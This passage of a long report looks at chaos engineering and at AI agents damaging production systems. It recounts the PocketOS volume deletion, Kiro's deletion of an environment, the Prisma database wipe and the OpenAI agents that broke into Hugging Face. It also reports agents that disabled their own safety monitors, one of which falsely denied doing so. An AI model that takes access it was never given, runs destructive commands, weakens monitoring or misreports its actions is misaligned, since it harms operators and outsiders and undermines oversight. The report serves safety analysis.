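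The test destroyed a third of the machines that process Honeycomb's own monitoring data, and some of those data were lost. As a result, one graph alarmed the engineers because it seemed to show that Honeycomb had stopped receiving almost all of its customers' data. Measurements from Amazon's equipment confirmed that the customers' data were still arriving. A stop condition that relied on this graph would have ended a successful test without bringing back any of the destroyed servers. A stop condition should therefore use at least one measurement from outside the system under test.

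### In 2025, the cleanup did the damage

Honeycomb runs exercises like this every year. On 5 December 2025 it tested the loss of a zone in its European region, and the system again withstood the loss. The serious damage came afterwards, while engineers were following written instructions for restoring the system.

In *Incident Report*, the company's own analysis, Hebert explains how this happened. Kafka divides data into partitions and stores them on servers called brokers. Honeycomb keeps three copies of each partition, one in each zone. In a system with six brokers, two in each zone, the failure of one zone removes two brokers and leaves two complete copies of each partition. Two replacement brokers start in the remaining zones and begin copying data. When the failed zone returns, the engineers need to spread the load over all three zones again, and their instructions for this included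 destroying some of the brokers.

This time, the cleanup destroyed older brokers that held complete copies while the replacements' copies were still incomplete. If it removes one old broker from each of the two surviving zones, any partition whose two complete copies were on those brokers has none left. There are four possible pairs with one old broker from each zone, so if the partitions are spread evenly, a quarter of them lose every complete copy.

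Honeycomb had practised the exercise four times on smaller test systems without trouble. The smallest possible system has three brokers. The test destroys one and the cleanup destroys another, so one complete copy of everything always remains. The instructions had been flawed all along, but the flaw was very unlikely to cause damage on so small a system. Hebert adds that the engineers had paid more attention to parts of the exercise that seemed riskier. Honeycomb also had documents describing how to run similar exercises safely, but most people did not know about them or could not find them.

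Honeycomb's *Querying and Ingest issues in EU* reports that within 12 minutes, alerts showed that about a quarter of the usual partitions for customer data could not accept anything new. So many alerts arrived that the engineers took about an hour and a half to notice that the servers receiving data were returning errors to customers in general. Honeycomb's customers rely on it to warn them about trouble in their own systems, and one type of warning did not go out for more than 22 hours. The programs responsible for that warning had reported that they were healthy.

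The next day, the brokers began to run out of disk space, and Honeycomb stopped accepting data from its European customers for 6 hours and 23 minutes. It solved the problem by turning off a feature that moves older data to cheaper storage, which freed the disks at once but also helped make the damage to Kafka's internal records "more or less irreversible". On 10 December, when engineers tried to delete and recreate some damaged parts, they lost the ability to manage the whole group of brokers. The group could still receive and pass on data, but nobody could safely repair it.

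The engineers decided to move everything to a new set of brokers, but one of Honeycomb's safety checks made this harder. Its search engine does not process data if Kafka's numbering of the messages jumps backwards, since this could mean it is about to duplicate or lose some. A new set of brokers starts numbering from zero, so the engineers had to change the search engine before the move. They practised the move in a test environment on 15 December and completed it the next day without major problems. Honeycomb closed the incident on 17 December. It had permanently lost about four days of data from its Activity Log, a feature that was still in testing. Hebert explains in *Honeycomb Incident Report* that the company took planned downtime in May 2026 to replace its decade-old Kafka systems in Europe and the US.

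In 2024, Honeycomb destroyed a third of its infrastructure at once, and the errors lasted for seconds. In 2025, a routine cleanup step after a test destroyed brokers and did far more damage. An agent following the same cleanup instructions would probably have destroyed the same brokers. A simple program could have prevented this by checking, before allowing anyone to destroy a broker, that every partition would still have a complete copy elsewhere. Approvals, caps or monitoring that ended with the test would not have covered the cleanup. An experiment should therefore count as finished only when the system has recovered its spare copies and capacity, and until then the cleanup needs the same controls as the fault.

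### What to rehearse before an agent may act

Google's blocked-database outage lasted longer because nobody had tried the rollback beforehand, and Honeycomb's rehearsals used a system too small to reveal the flaw. An agent's operator therefore needs to show that the whole procedure, from the fault to the end of the cleanup, has worked on a copy that resembles production in the ways that affect recovery. Honeycomb would have needed a test system with several brokers in each zone, but not necessarily as much data as production.

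The number of rehearsals matters too. A procedure that fails one time in five has about a 41% chance of succeeding four times in a row, but only about a 7% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. This calculation applies only if the copy can fail in the same way as production. A hundred more runs on Honeycomb's smallest system would have added almost no evidence about this flaw.

The operator should also rehearse stopping the experiment while the fault is active, through the same route that people would use in an emergency. Slack's tool presumably worked whenever Slack was up, so a test under normal conditions would not have exposed its problem. In another run, the operator should cut off the monitoring data and check that the experiment ends.

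Someone should also shut down the agent halfway through. The fault an agent has caused may continue after the agent stops, and if the agent was responsible for the cleanup, stopping it could leave the system half restored. The AWS service avoids part of this problem by completing any restoration steps before the experiment ends. A company that uses agents could similarly have a separate program store the restoration plan and carry it out even after the agent stops. People should be able to interrupt that program too, in case the plan is wrong, as it was at Honeycomb.

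Some actions cannot be reversed, so the team cannot rehearse reversing them. When such an action destroys something replaceable, such as a server, the team can practise building the replacement instead, as Honeycomb did in 2024. An agent should not destroy something irreplaceable, such as the only copy of a file, as part of an experiment, because no result would be worth a loss that the team could avoid by making a copy first.

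An agent that decides by itself to disrupt something will probably not have rehearsed stopping the disruption or restoring the system. It may be able to restart a server or disconnect a network, but not to predict how long recovery will take or which other systems will fail in the meantime. Its operator can limit the danger by giving it access only to disruptive actions that have a tested recovery procedure.

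### When people are too slow

GitHub's engineers reversed their change within two minutes of an alert during a test they had planned, which is probably close to the best that people can do. Suppose a failure affects 1% of users and the share doubles every 15 seconds. It affects 4% after 30 seconds and everyone after about 100 seconds. An alarm that checks every ten seconds and stops the fault after two or three bad readings might limit it to around 4%. A person who takes two minutes would act after the fault had reached everyone, but could still shorten the outage.

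Before approving an experiment, a team should compare how quickly the harm could grow with how long it would take to notice and stop it. If people would be too slow, the experiment needs an automatic stop. If even that would be too slow, the team has to limit the fault itself, for example by exposing fewer users to it. In Imoto's payment test, the automatic stop came too late, and the delay did no harm only because the test ran on a copy.

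The automatic stop should be a simple program, separate from the agent that runs the experiment, because an agent might wait for more evidence or try to repair the problem before stopping the experiment. Its reasoning also takes time, and it may be wrong about the cause. A person or another agent can investigate after the fault has ended.

When there is more time, people should decide. As Honeycomb's disks filled up in December 2025, the engineers had 30% of the space left and were losing about 5% an hour. They agreed to cut off all incoming data if the disks became 95% full, which gave them about five hours to find another solution. They did not find one in time and cut off the data at about that point. This deliberate disruption was easy to justify because the system would have stopped accepting data within minutes anyway, and the engineers feared that completely full disks would be impossible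 to repair.

Later that day, an engineer who had just joined the effort suggested turning off the storage feature, a fix that had worked in a 2021 outage. If someone had suggested it that morning, Honeycomb might not have had to cut off its customers. An agent might have correctly concluded that cutting off the data was better than letting the disks fill up, but missed the better option because only a few people remembered it. When an agent has hours to spare, it should propose the disruption and ask whether anyone knows an alternative.

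## What happened when AI agents disrupted production systems

In most published cases of an AI agent damaging a live system, the agent was doing routine work, such as redesigning web pages, and deleted something people depended on by mistake. These cases show what can happen when an agent can cause failures in production without the limits, approvals and recovery plans that chaos engineers use. In 2026, however, agents at OpenAI deliberately attacked another company and weakened monitoring systems.

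### PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds

PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car rental businesses manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an agent using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the live system. The founder, Crane, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent found a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the hosting company Railway.

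Nobody had given the agent a credential for this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. It then ran a single command that took nine seconds to delete the volume holding both the production database and the backups Railway kept with it.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weaker evidence than that word suggests, because a language model can write a plausible explanation that does not describe what led to the command. The agent also quoted a rule from its instructions against destructive commands the user had not requested. As quoted, the rule covers commands in git, a program for tracking changes to code. This deletion did not go through git, which shows how a rule written for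 one kind of command can miss a more damaging one.

Crane and Railway evidently describe the same credential in different ways. Crane says its purpose was to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes it as a long-lived token with access to everything in the account.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane writes that nobody can limit Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource. According to Abdelwahab, Railway already offered tokens for a single workspace or project, and customers could restrict a project token to one environment. Abdelwahab concedes that the broadest token was the easiest to create. Crane seems to be wrong about environments but may be right about operations, since Abdelwahab mentions detailed permissions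 only for outside apps that act on a user's behalf. PocketOS might have needed a token restricted to production to manage its web addresses, and that token could presumably still have deleted the production volume.

PocketOS first had to restore a three-month-old backup. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. Railway recovered the data soon afterwards, and Tom's Hardware reproduces Crane's 27 April announcement of the recovery. The deletion was reversible because Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, although the agent's command had made the backups look unavailable. PocketOS did not know about the off-site backups,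 so it could not have planned to rely on them.

A delay would have helped, but a stop condition would not have, because one command did all the damage. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so that people could cancel them, but the older interface the agent used carried them out immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface.

### Amazon's Kiro and the argument over "user error"

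In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, failed in one region. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the interruption lasted 13 hours and followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*). Engineers had let Kiro work on the system, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineer using them, and that the engineers had not obtained a second person's approval, which such changes normally need.

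Amazon replied that the cause was user error. It said someone had misconfigured a role, which is a set of permissions, and that this could have happened with any tool. It also said the interruption was brief and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. Amazon has nevertheless made peer review mandatory for production access.

Both explanations can be true. The deletion required both the broad permissions and Kiro's choice of that repair. Amazon's comparison with other tools is also incomplete. An ordinary script with the same role would have deleted the environment only if someone had written it to do so, whereas Kiro came up with the plan itself. A company that gives agents its engineers' permissions therefore needs to work out which of those permissions have been safe only because the engineers knew when not to use them.

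Neither side is neutral, since Amazon sells Kiro and the newspaper relied on unnamed employees. They also disagree about a second outage, which three employees linked to an older Amazon coding assistant. Amazon told the newspaper that this event had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. The next day, it said the claim that the event had affected AWS at all was "entirely false". Amazon's analysis of the December outage is internal, so outsiders cannot use it to check either account.

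### A comparison that emptied a database

In July 2026, a developer's personal website lost the contents of its production database. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), retells the developer's Reddit post. The developer was reworking some of the site's pages with Claude Opus 5 and had connected the agent directly to the production database. The agent had permission to run commands and fix problems with the database's structure and content.

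The agent used Prisma, a database management tool, to run a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command uses a scratch database, which Prisma empties and rebuilds, but the agent gave it the address of the production database instead. Prisma emptied the production database and started rebuilding it from an outdated set of instructions. Within about ten minutes, the site had lost the contents of all 22 tables, including its users and reviews. Two of the tables disappeared because the old instructions did not include them. The developer restored some of the data from backups and could recover much of the rest from other sources, but still had to rebuild parts of the site.

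The details suggest that the agent put the production database's address where Prisma expected the address of a disposable one. This is a narrower mistake than the one in Antipov's headline, which describes the agent as confusing production with a test system. The agent may have correctly identified both databases. A person reviewing the command might also have missed the error, because a comparison sounds harmless. Facebook's 2021 outage similarly began with a command that was only supposed to measure spare capacity.

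In the July case, the agent noticed the damage within minutes, stopped, and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. Abdelwahab argues that agents tend to keep going after a mistake, when a person would stop and ask for help. This case is only one counterexample, and the agent stopped too late to save the data.

A year earlier, an agent made by the software company Replit had reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the system. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent afterwards apologised for a "catastrophic failure". The freeze had not removed the agent's ability to delete the database. Suspending its write access during the freeze would have protected the data even if the agent ignored its instructions.

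### Which norms were missing

The table compares the three cases with the fullest accounts.

| Case | Access | Mistaken assumption | Harm | Recovery | Missing norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A token for the whole hosting account | The deletion would affect only the test copy | Database deleted in 9 seconds | All data back within about three days | Narrow credentials, a known way to restore the data |
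| Kiro | An engineer's permissions, broader than intended | Deleting and recreating the environment was the best repair | One service down for 13 hours | Service restored | A second person's approval, a limit on what the agent could delete |
| Personal website | Direct access to the production database | The production database could serve as a scratch copy | 22 tables emptied in about 10 minutes | Partial, from backups and other sources | A separate test database, a trial run |

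Most of these controls are older than chaos engineering. Administrators have long known to keep backups away from the original data and to give each program only the access it needs. A company should have these controls in place before it runs any experiments in production.

Limiting how many things an agent may change would have done little to prevent the harm in these cases. The PocketOS agent deleted one volume and the July agent emptied one database, so a limit of one deletion an hour would have allowed both. As in Google's blocked-database test, the number of targets was a poor measure of the harm, because a small company may keep all its data on a single volume.

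In all three cases, an agent or its tool tried to repair a system by deleting and rebuilding, even though something in that system needed to be preserved. This is a normal way to repair a test environment, where nothing needs to be preserved. Agents may have picked up the habit from software development, where test copies are common, but none of the accounts establishes this.

Written instructions failed to prevent the deletion at PocketOS, and Crane concludes that the systems that carry out commands must enforce the limits. This seems right, though looking only at incidents makes instructions look less reliable than they are, because nobody writes a post when an agent obeys a rule against deletion. The cases show that instructions sometimes fail, but not how often. Even a rare failure justifies a stronger control when an action could destroy a company's only usable copy of its data.

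### Agents that acted on purpose

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices. They worked there for a total of six days and looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July.

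*Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a Spanish-language summary from Argentina's national defence university (UNDEF), reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them later took part in the attack. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI initially reported that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test. METR judged that their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored it.

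Neither motive makes the intrusion a resilience experiment, and Hugging Face had not agreed to one. The agents knew they were entering another organisation's systems, whereas the agent at PocketOS apparently did not know it was deleting production data. The attack also lasted for days, so people could have intervened if their monitoring had revealed it.

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that an agent repairing a testing system on 3 October switched off security alerts. It had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer it had not. OpenAI also found several cases of agents starting software with the monitoring off.

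OpenAI says it does not yet know whether these agents followed their instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. In the first case, if the alerts went out through the chat app, the agent may have switched them off to obey its instruction literally. The false denial in the second case is harder to explain this way, although an agent can also misreport its work by mistake.

Whatever the motive, both agents weakened the kind of monitoring that chaos engineers require before they cause a failure. The denial did further damage because the programmer might otherwise have turned the monitor back on. The July agent that destroyed a database reported it immediately, but this one denied its actions, so operators cannot depend on agents to report what they do and need a record that agents cannot change.

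Deliberate actions by agents also call for stronger controls than mistakes do. A narrow credential will stop an agent that has misunderstood its target, provided the agent does not look for another credential. The OpenAI agents in July got around the isolation between them. The PocketOS case was partly a mistake and partly deliberate, because the agent was wrong about which data it would delete but chose to look for access that nobody had given it. A company that limits an agent's credentials therefore also has to keep other credentials out of the agent's reach.

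### Is every agent action an unregistered experiment?

Sayali Patil, the infrastructure engineer who proposed a shared "resilience budget", argues more broadly in the same VentureBeat article that "every agent action is a chaos event", because an agent that restarts or reconfigures something disturbs the system much as a deliberate fault does. Patil wants companies to model such actions as experiments as well as log them. Patil adds that reviews after an outage tend to record a restart or an overloaded connection pool but leave out the agent that caused it. Patil has filed a patent on a chaos engineering method and so has some stake in the comparison.

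The PocketOS agent's deletion of a volume was not an experiment in the literal sense, because an experiment starts with a hypothesis and the agent wasn't testing whether the company could survive the loss. Any accident can expose a weakness, and this one revealed that the newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old. It also led Railway to change its software.

The claim is also too broad. Agents spend much of their time reading files and making easily reversible changes, and human engineers also change live systems all day. If all of this counts as chaos engineering, the term no longer distinguishes the actions that need special care.

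Patil's more specific remedy would require an agent to check how much extra strain the system could bear before acting, and to wait or call a person if the answer was too little. This check would probably have allowed the agent to delete PocketOS's volume, since nothing in Crane's account suggests that the system was under strain. It likely would not have protected the personal website either. Spare capacity matters when an agent restarts a service at peak traffic, which is Patil's main example, but it doesn't show whether the agent has chosen the right target or whether anyone can undo the action.

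Registering each action in advance, as Slack does with its exercises, would help only if something other than the agent supplied the facts. The PocketOS agent mistook the volume for a staging volume, so it would presumably have registered the deletion as one of a staging volume, and the entry would have looked harmless. A useful registry would have to check the volume independently, find that the live system was using it, and block the deletion.

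A narrower version of Patil's argument is more convincing. Any agent action that could delete, disable or overwrite part of a live system should meet the same conditions as a deliberate fault, whatever the agent is trying to achieve. This is also more practical than treating every action as an experiment. If an agent takes 400 actions a day and 2% are potentially destructive, people have to examine eight closely instead of 400.

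Patil could reply that the public cases are unrepresentative, because an agent that deletes a database is hard to overlook, while one that restarts a service at the wrong moment is recorded as just another restart. This is plausible, and it would mean that failures of the kind Patil describes could be common even though none of the well-documented cases is clearly an example. The public record is too poor to show whether they are.

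### How far to trust the record

Some reported agent incidents did not involve agents. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the edited second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*, weeks before its premiere, after the production company gave it access to a server. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, repeated the story and included a denial from the broadcaster, TV4, which blamed the "human factor", but noted that the denial did not fully rule out AI involvement. Five days later, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4's investigation had found human error and no AI involvement. A backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, but the editors had to cut the season again, and TV4 moved the premiere to 2027.

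TV4's finding is the best evidence available, so this case does not belong in a count of agent incidents. Anyone who collected cases in the first few days would probably have included it.

Companies can also remove mentions of AI from their incident documents. Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in one week of March 2026, including one that Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* says blocked checkout and account access for six hours. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that AI was not the cause. The deletion might have corrected an error or hidden something embarrassing. In either case, a researcher who saw only the final document would have had no reason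 to count any of the outages as AI-related.

Individual reports can be even harder to check. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes a developer's claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The developer made the claim in a Reddit post and has since deleted it. The only source for the July database loss is also a Reddit post, though a much more detailed one. The PocketOS case has the strongest evidence because the customer and the hosting company both published accounts. They agree on the command, the token and the lost volume, but blame each other for the rest.

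Public incident databases mostly repeat press reports. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page mentions that Railway helped PocketOS recover data. But the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, lists "significant data loss" and does not mention the recovery. Anyone using the OECD entry to estimate how often agents cause permanent losses would miscount this case.

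Vendors also produce counts. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from Cyera, which sells products for securing agents, presents 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The count may be accurate, but it cannot show how risky agents are without the number of times agents did similar work. Suppose the 188 cases are a tenth of a true total of 1,880. If agents had carried out 10 million comparable tasks, about one in 5,300 would have caused damage. If they had carried out a billion, about one in 530,000 would have. A company might reasonably give agents some work at the lower risk that it would not give them at the higher one.

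Trends in reported incidents are hard to interpret without knowing how much AI use grew. Patil cites a 21% rise in reported AI incidents from 2024 to 2025 and argues that this understates the exposure. But if AI use doubled over that period, reported incidents per use fell by about 40%. The public cases also can't show whether agents damage production systems more often than people do. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it did not publish the comparison in its replies to the Kiro reports.

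According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants AI companies to log agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious cases in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work. Such logs would reduce the dependence on Reddit posts and leaked documents, but they would cover the companies that build the models better than the many businesses that use them. To calculate incident rates, researchers would also need logs of ordinary work that show how many times agents deleted or restarted something in production, how many of those actions people had to reverse, and how many they could not reverse.

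## Deliberate tests of physical systems

People could repair most of the damage in the software cases, but a test of a power station or a fire-suppression system can injure people or wreck machinery, and a rollback can't reverse that harm. Engineers ran such tests long before chaos engineering existed. Three of these tests show which software norms still help when rollback is impossible.

### Chernobyl: a safety test under the wrong conditions

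Chernobyl's Unit 4 reactor exploded on 26 April 1986 during a safety test. A reactor needs cooling water even after it shuts down, and the pumps that supply it need electricity. The designers had assumed that if the plant lost outside power, the turbine would keep spinning and run the pumps for a while. A 1982 test on the neighbouring Unit 3 showed that the turbine could not supply suitable power for long enough. The plant put Unit 4 into service in December 1983 without testing whether its turbine could run the pumps, and engineers ran further tests with improved equipment in 1984 and 1985.

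The plan called for 700 megawatts of heat, about a fifth of full power. On the afternoon of 25 April, with the reactor at half power, the operators disconnected the emergency cooling system as the plan required. The Kiev grid controller then asked them to postpone the test, and they ran the reactor for another nine hours with emergency cooling still disconnected. After midnight, the power fell to about 30 megawatts during a switch between automatic control systems. The operators could raise it only to 200 megawatts, and they started the test at that level.

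To get even that far, they had to withdraw most of the control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the nuclear reaction. This was necessary because xenon, a by-product that also absorbs neutrons, had built up in the core while the power was low. The rules required the operators to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, but engineers later calculated that only eight remained. The operators probably did not know this. The computer that calculated the figure was about 50 metres from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result, and had become unreliable.

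The test began at 1:23:04, and for about half a minute the readings stayed within the expected range. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency stop button, for reasons that a later Soviet commission could not establish. Three seconds later, alarms showed the power rising too fast. After another six seconds, a signal indicated that a fuel channel had burst.

The emergency stop probably helped destroy the reactor. Each control rod had a section of graphite below its absorbing part, and there was water below the graphite. As a fully withdrawn rod came down, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction there sped up before the absorbing part arrived. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in. Meanwhile, the extra heat turned more water to steam, which in this reactor design sped up the reaction further. Staff at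 another Soviet plant, Ignalina, had discovered the rod fault in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants and promised changes, but never made them.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at first accepted a Soviet account that put nearly all the blame on the operators. Its revised report, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), attributes much more of the blame to the reactor's design. It also finds that the disabled protections mattered less than previously believed. Plant rules permitted most of the changes, and the missing emergency cooling did not affect the accident. An automatic shutdown that the operators had blocked might only have destroyed the reactor sooner. Some details remain in dispute. In *Nuclear Engineering International*, Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, rejects the claim that a high flow of water made the reactor unstable.

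The IAEA still criticises the Chernobyl operators for changing the test on the spot. No rule prohibited running the reactor at 200 megawatts, but nobody had analysed the test at that power. An automatic stop condition would not have helped, because the readings looked normal and shutting down the reactor was itself dangerous. According to the Soviet commission, by 0:30, almost an hour before the test, the operators may already have been unable to shut down the reactor in an emergency without damaging the core. A plan for a physical test therefore has to identify the last point at which people can stop it safely.

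### Aurora: destroying a generator on purpose

In March 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory set out to show that a cyberattack could destroy a generator. A connected generator must turn in step with the grid. If a circuit breaker disconnects the generator, it drifts out of step, and reconnecting it at the wrong moment forces the rotor abruptly back into step. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, says the researchers repeatedly disconnected and reconnected the generator until the stress damaged it. Gizmodo's *The True Story of the Computer Worm* reports that 21 lines of code wrecked the 27-ton machine in three minutes.

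Perry Pederson, who led the government programme behind the test, describes the preparations in Langner's *Aurora revisited by its original project lead* (2014). The team briefed the US Secretary of Homeland Security and got approval, and the laboratory assessed the risks frankly. Those who understood the physics "knew we were out to destroy a generator". The test seems to have gone to plan, but its violence surprised engineers who had spent weeks modelling it.

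The safety of the people involved depended mainly on where the test took place. The site is in a remote desert, and according to Wired, officials and electricity executives watched from an auditorium. Idaho National Laboratory says it runs its full-scale grid tests in "a safe and isolated configuration". The test may not have been fully isolated, because Control Global's *Misconceptions about Aurora* mentions a grid operator who saw no effect until the generator failed. For later generator tests at the laboratory, the Department of Energy's *DOE-ID NEPA CX Determination* calls for spill containment, and for barrier walls if an analysis of possible explosions shows they are needed.

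The Aurora test needed no rollback because the generator was expendable, but destroying it was worthwhile only if the owners of other generators acted on the result. Pederson says a company developed a protective device within months. However, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *To Secure the Electric Grid* (2009) reports that in October 2007 the chairman of a congressional subcommittee said he had reason to believe the electricity industry had not fully adopted the recommended protections.

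### ING Bank: a test that went as designed

On Saturday 10 September 2016, ING Bank tested the fire-suppression system at its main data centre in Bucharest. The system floods the rooms with inert gas, which does not harm electronics chemically. The discharge damaged servers and storage equipment, and customers could not use their cards, cash machines or online banking from 13:00 to 23:00. DCD's *Noise from fire drill breaks ING Bank data center* cites a report that more than a million customers were affected.

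ING confirmed that gas discharged during a fire drill had caused the damage that knocked its data center offline (*BBC News' Fire drill knocks ING bank's data centre offline*). "The drill went as designed, but we had collateral damage," a spokeswoman said in Motherboard's *A Loud Sound Just Shut Down a Bank's Data Center*. Unnamed sources told Motherboard that the gas pressure was higher than expected and that the noise exceeded 130 decibels, the most the bank's equipment could measure. Sound that loud can shake a hard drive's read and write heads off their tracks, but ING could not confirm to the BBC that noise was the reason for the damage.

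The bank called the event "exceptional and without precedent" in its history, according to Business Review (2016), but engineers elsewhere already knew about the hazard. In 2008 an engineer had filmed hard drives malfunctioning when he shouted at them. About a year before the test, Siemens had warned that noise below 110 decibels might affect drives. Sound pressure at 130 decibels is ten times that at 110.

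ING had a backup data centre nearby, but had to start its systems from cold. If the bank had moved its services there before releasing the gas, the same damage would probably have caused little interruption. It could also have tested some parts of the system without a full discharge. For example, Svensson's *Testing Our Gas-Based Fire Suppression System* describes how a Swedish computing centre tested in 2019 whether its halls were airtight enough to hold the gas.

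ING made another copy of its database before restoring the system. This may have lengthened the outage, but it protected the data from a mistake during the recovery. iTnews' *Fire tests blow bank data centre offline* reports that the bank also brought in 70 extra staff.

### Which software norms still work

| Test | Plan | Departure from plan | Protections | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | Test the turbine with the reactor at 700 MW | Reactor at 200 MW, with too few rods in the core | Emergency cooling off, shutdown rods faulty | Reactor destroyed |
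| Aurora | Wreck a generator | None reported | Remote site, review of risks | Generator destroyed as intended |
| ING Bank | Release fire-suppression gas | Gas pressure reportedly too high | Backup site not ready to take over | Storage damaged, services down for 10 hours |

Limiting who and what a test can harm works at least as well for machines as for software. Aurora's researchers accepted the loss of one generator and kept people away from it. Requiring approval also works for machines, but approval only covers the hazards that the approvers know about, and ING's approvers presumably never considered noise.

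Small trials are less reliable for physical systems than for software. Netflix can expose 0.2% of its traffic to a fault and estimate what would happen to the rest. Physical damage often begins at a threshold, so engineers might learn nothing about a full discharge from a quiet discharge of one gas cylinder. Small trials are still useful if engineers measure something that rises before the damage starts, such as noise or vibration.

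Rollback is the norm that fails for physical systems, because replacing a machine does not undo an injury it caused. Industrial engineers therefore put more effort into deciding whether a test may start.

### Hazard analysis and STPA

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for ways an activity could cause harm. In one method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts look for dangerous commands as well as broken parts. They list the losses they want to prevent, then map who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller gets. For every command, they ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, give it in the wrong conditions, give it too early or too late, stop it too soon, or continue it too long.

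These questions apply well to Chernobyl. An engineer who asked only what would happen if the shutdown rods jammed would have missed the danger, because the rods started moving as designed. An engineer using STPA would also ask when inserting the rods could be harmful, and it could be when nearly all of them were fully withdrawn.

Google's slides from March 2026 present Fragere, a method by the engineer Yury Niño that combines STPA with chaos engineering. Engineers turn each critical unsafe command into a hypothesis and inject a fault or a difficult input to test it. Niño's example is a conversational agent for a bank. One unsafe command would be making a payment the customer has not confirmed. In the test, a customer says something like "If I save $500 this month, I'll buy that $2,000 laptop," and the agent should not buy anything. Another test delays the bank's systems by five seconds to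 see whether the agent and the bank end up with different records of a transaction.

Fragere gives engineers a better way to choose a fault than picking one at random. The slides include no figures on whether it finds more hazards than ordinary chaos engineering, and all the examples involve software. Niño runs the experiments in a test environment rather than in production, which is the right default for machinery. STPA can prompt an engineer to ask whether releasing gas could be dangerous while hard drives are running, but someone still has to know that noise can damage the drives.

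### Work permits and the duty to abandon a test

A work permit is a signed document that authorises one job on particular equipment for a limited time. It lists the hazards and the required precautions, such as locking valves shut. The person who issues it usually checks the equipment first. When the job ends, someone signs the permit again so that the next shift knows the equipment's condition.

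A permit is like a precise approval for a software agent, but it also requires a physical inspection. A maintenance database may show that a pump is available while a technician is still working inside it. An agent that relies on the database cannot rule this out.

A permit is valid only for the conditions it describes, so if those change, the team has to stop and get a new one. At Chernobyl, the operators changed the test conditions to suit what the reactor could do. The IAEA writes that in such a situation "tests should cease while a carefully preplanned process is followed" to evaluate the change. It believes that better safety reviews and independent approval of changes would have done much to prevent the accident.

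This duty conflicts with a capable AI agent's useful tendency to look for another route to a goal when one fails. An agent that could not reach 700 megawatts might find a way to continue the test at 200, as the operators did. The starting conditions should therefore be fixed numbers that a separate program checks and the agent cannot change.

The program also needs measurements recent enough to enforce its limits. At Chernobyl, the figure for the number of rods was up to 15 minutes old, so nobody could have used it to enforce the minimum. After the accident, the Soviet authorities doubled the minimum from 15 rods to 30, and plants with this type of reactor added a display of the number to their control rooms.

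### Interlocks that do not depend on the controller

A safety interlock is a device that blocks or stops an action in unsafe conditions. A common type cuts the power when someone opens a machine's guard. The interlock has to work independently of the controller, so that the same error cannot make both fail.

Checks that appear independent can depend on the same input. *A Tale of Two Out-of-Phase Synchronizing Events at BC Hydro* (Nagpal, Gu and colleagues, 2022) describes how staff at a Canadian electricity company connected a generator to the grid 180 degrees out of step without noticing, an accidental version of the Aurora test. The company had an automatic synchroniser, a dial for the staff to watch and a relay to check the timing. All three relied on the same voltage signal, which a wiring error had inverted, so all three were wrong in the same way.

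A simple calculation shows how much a shared fault matters. If p₁ and p₂ are the chances that the controller and the interlock fail for separate reasons, and s is the chance of a fault that defeats both, then

chance that both fail ≈ s + p₁ × p₂

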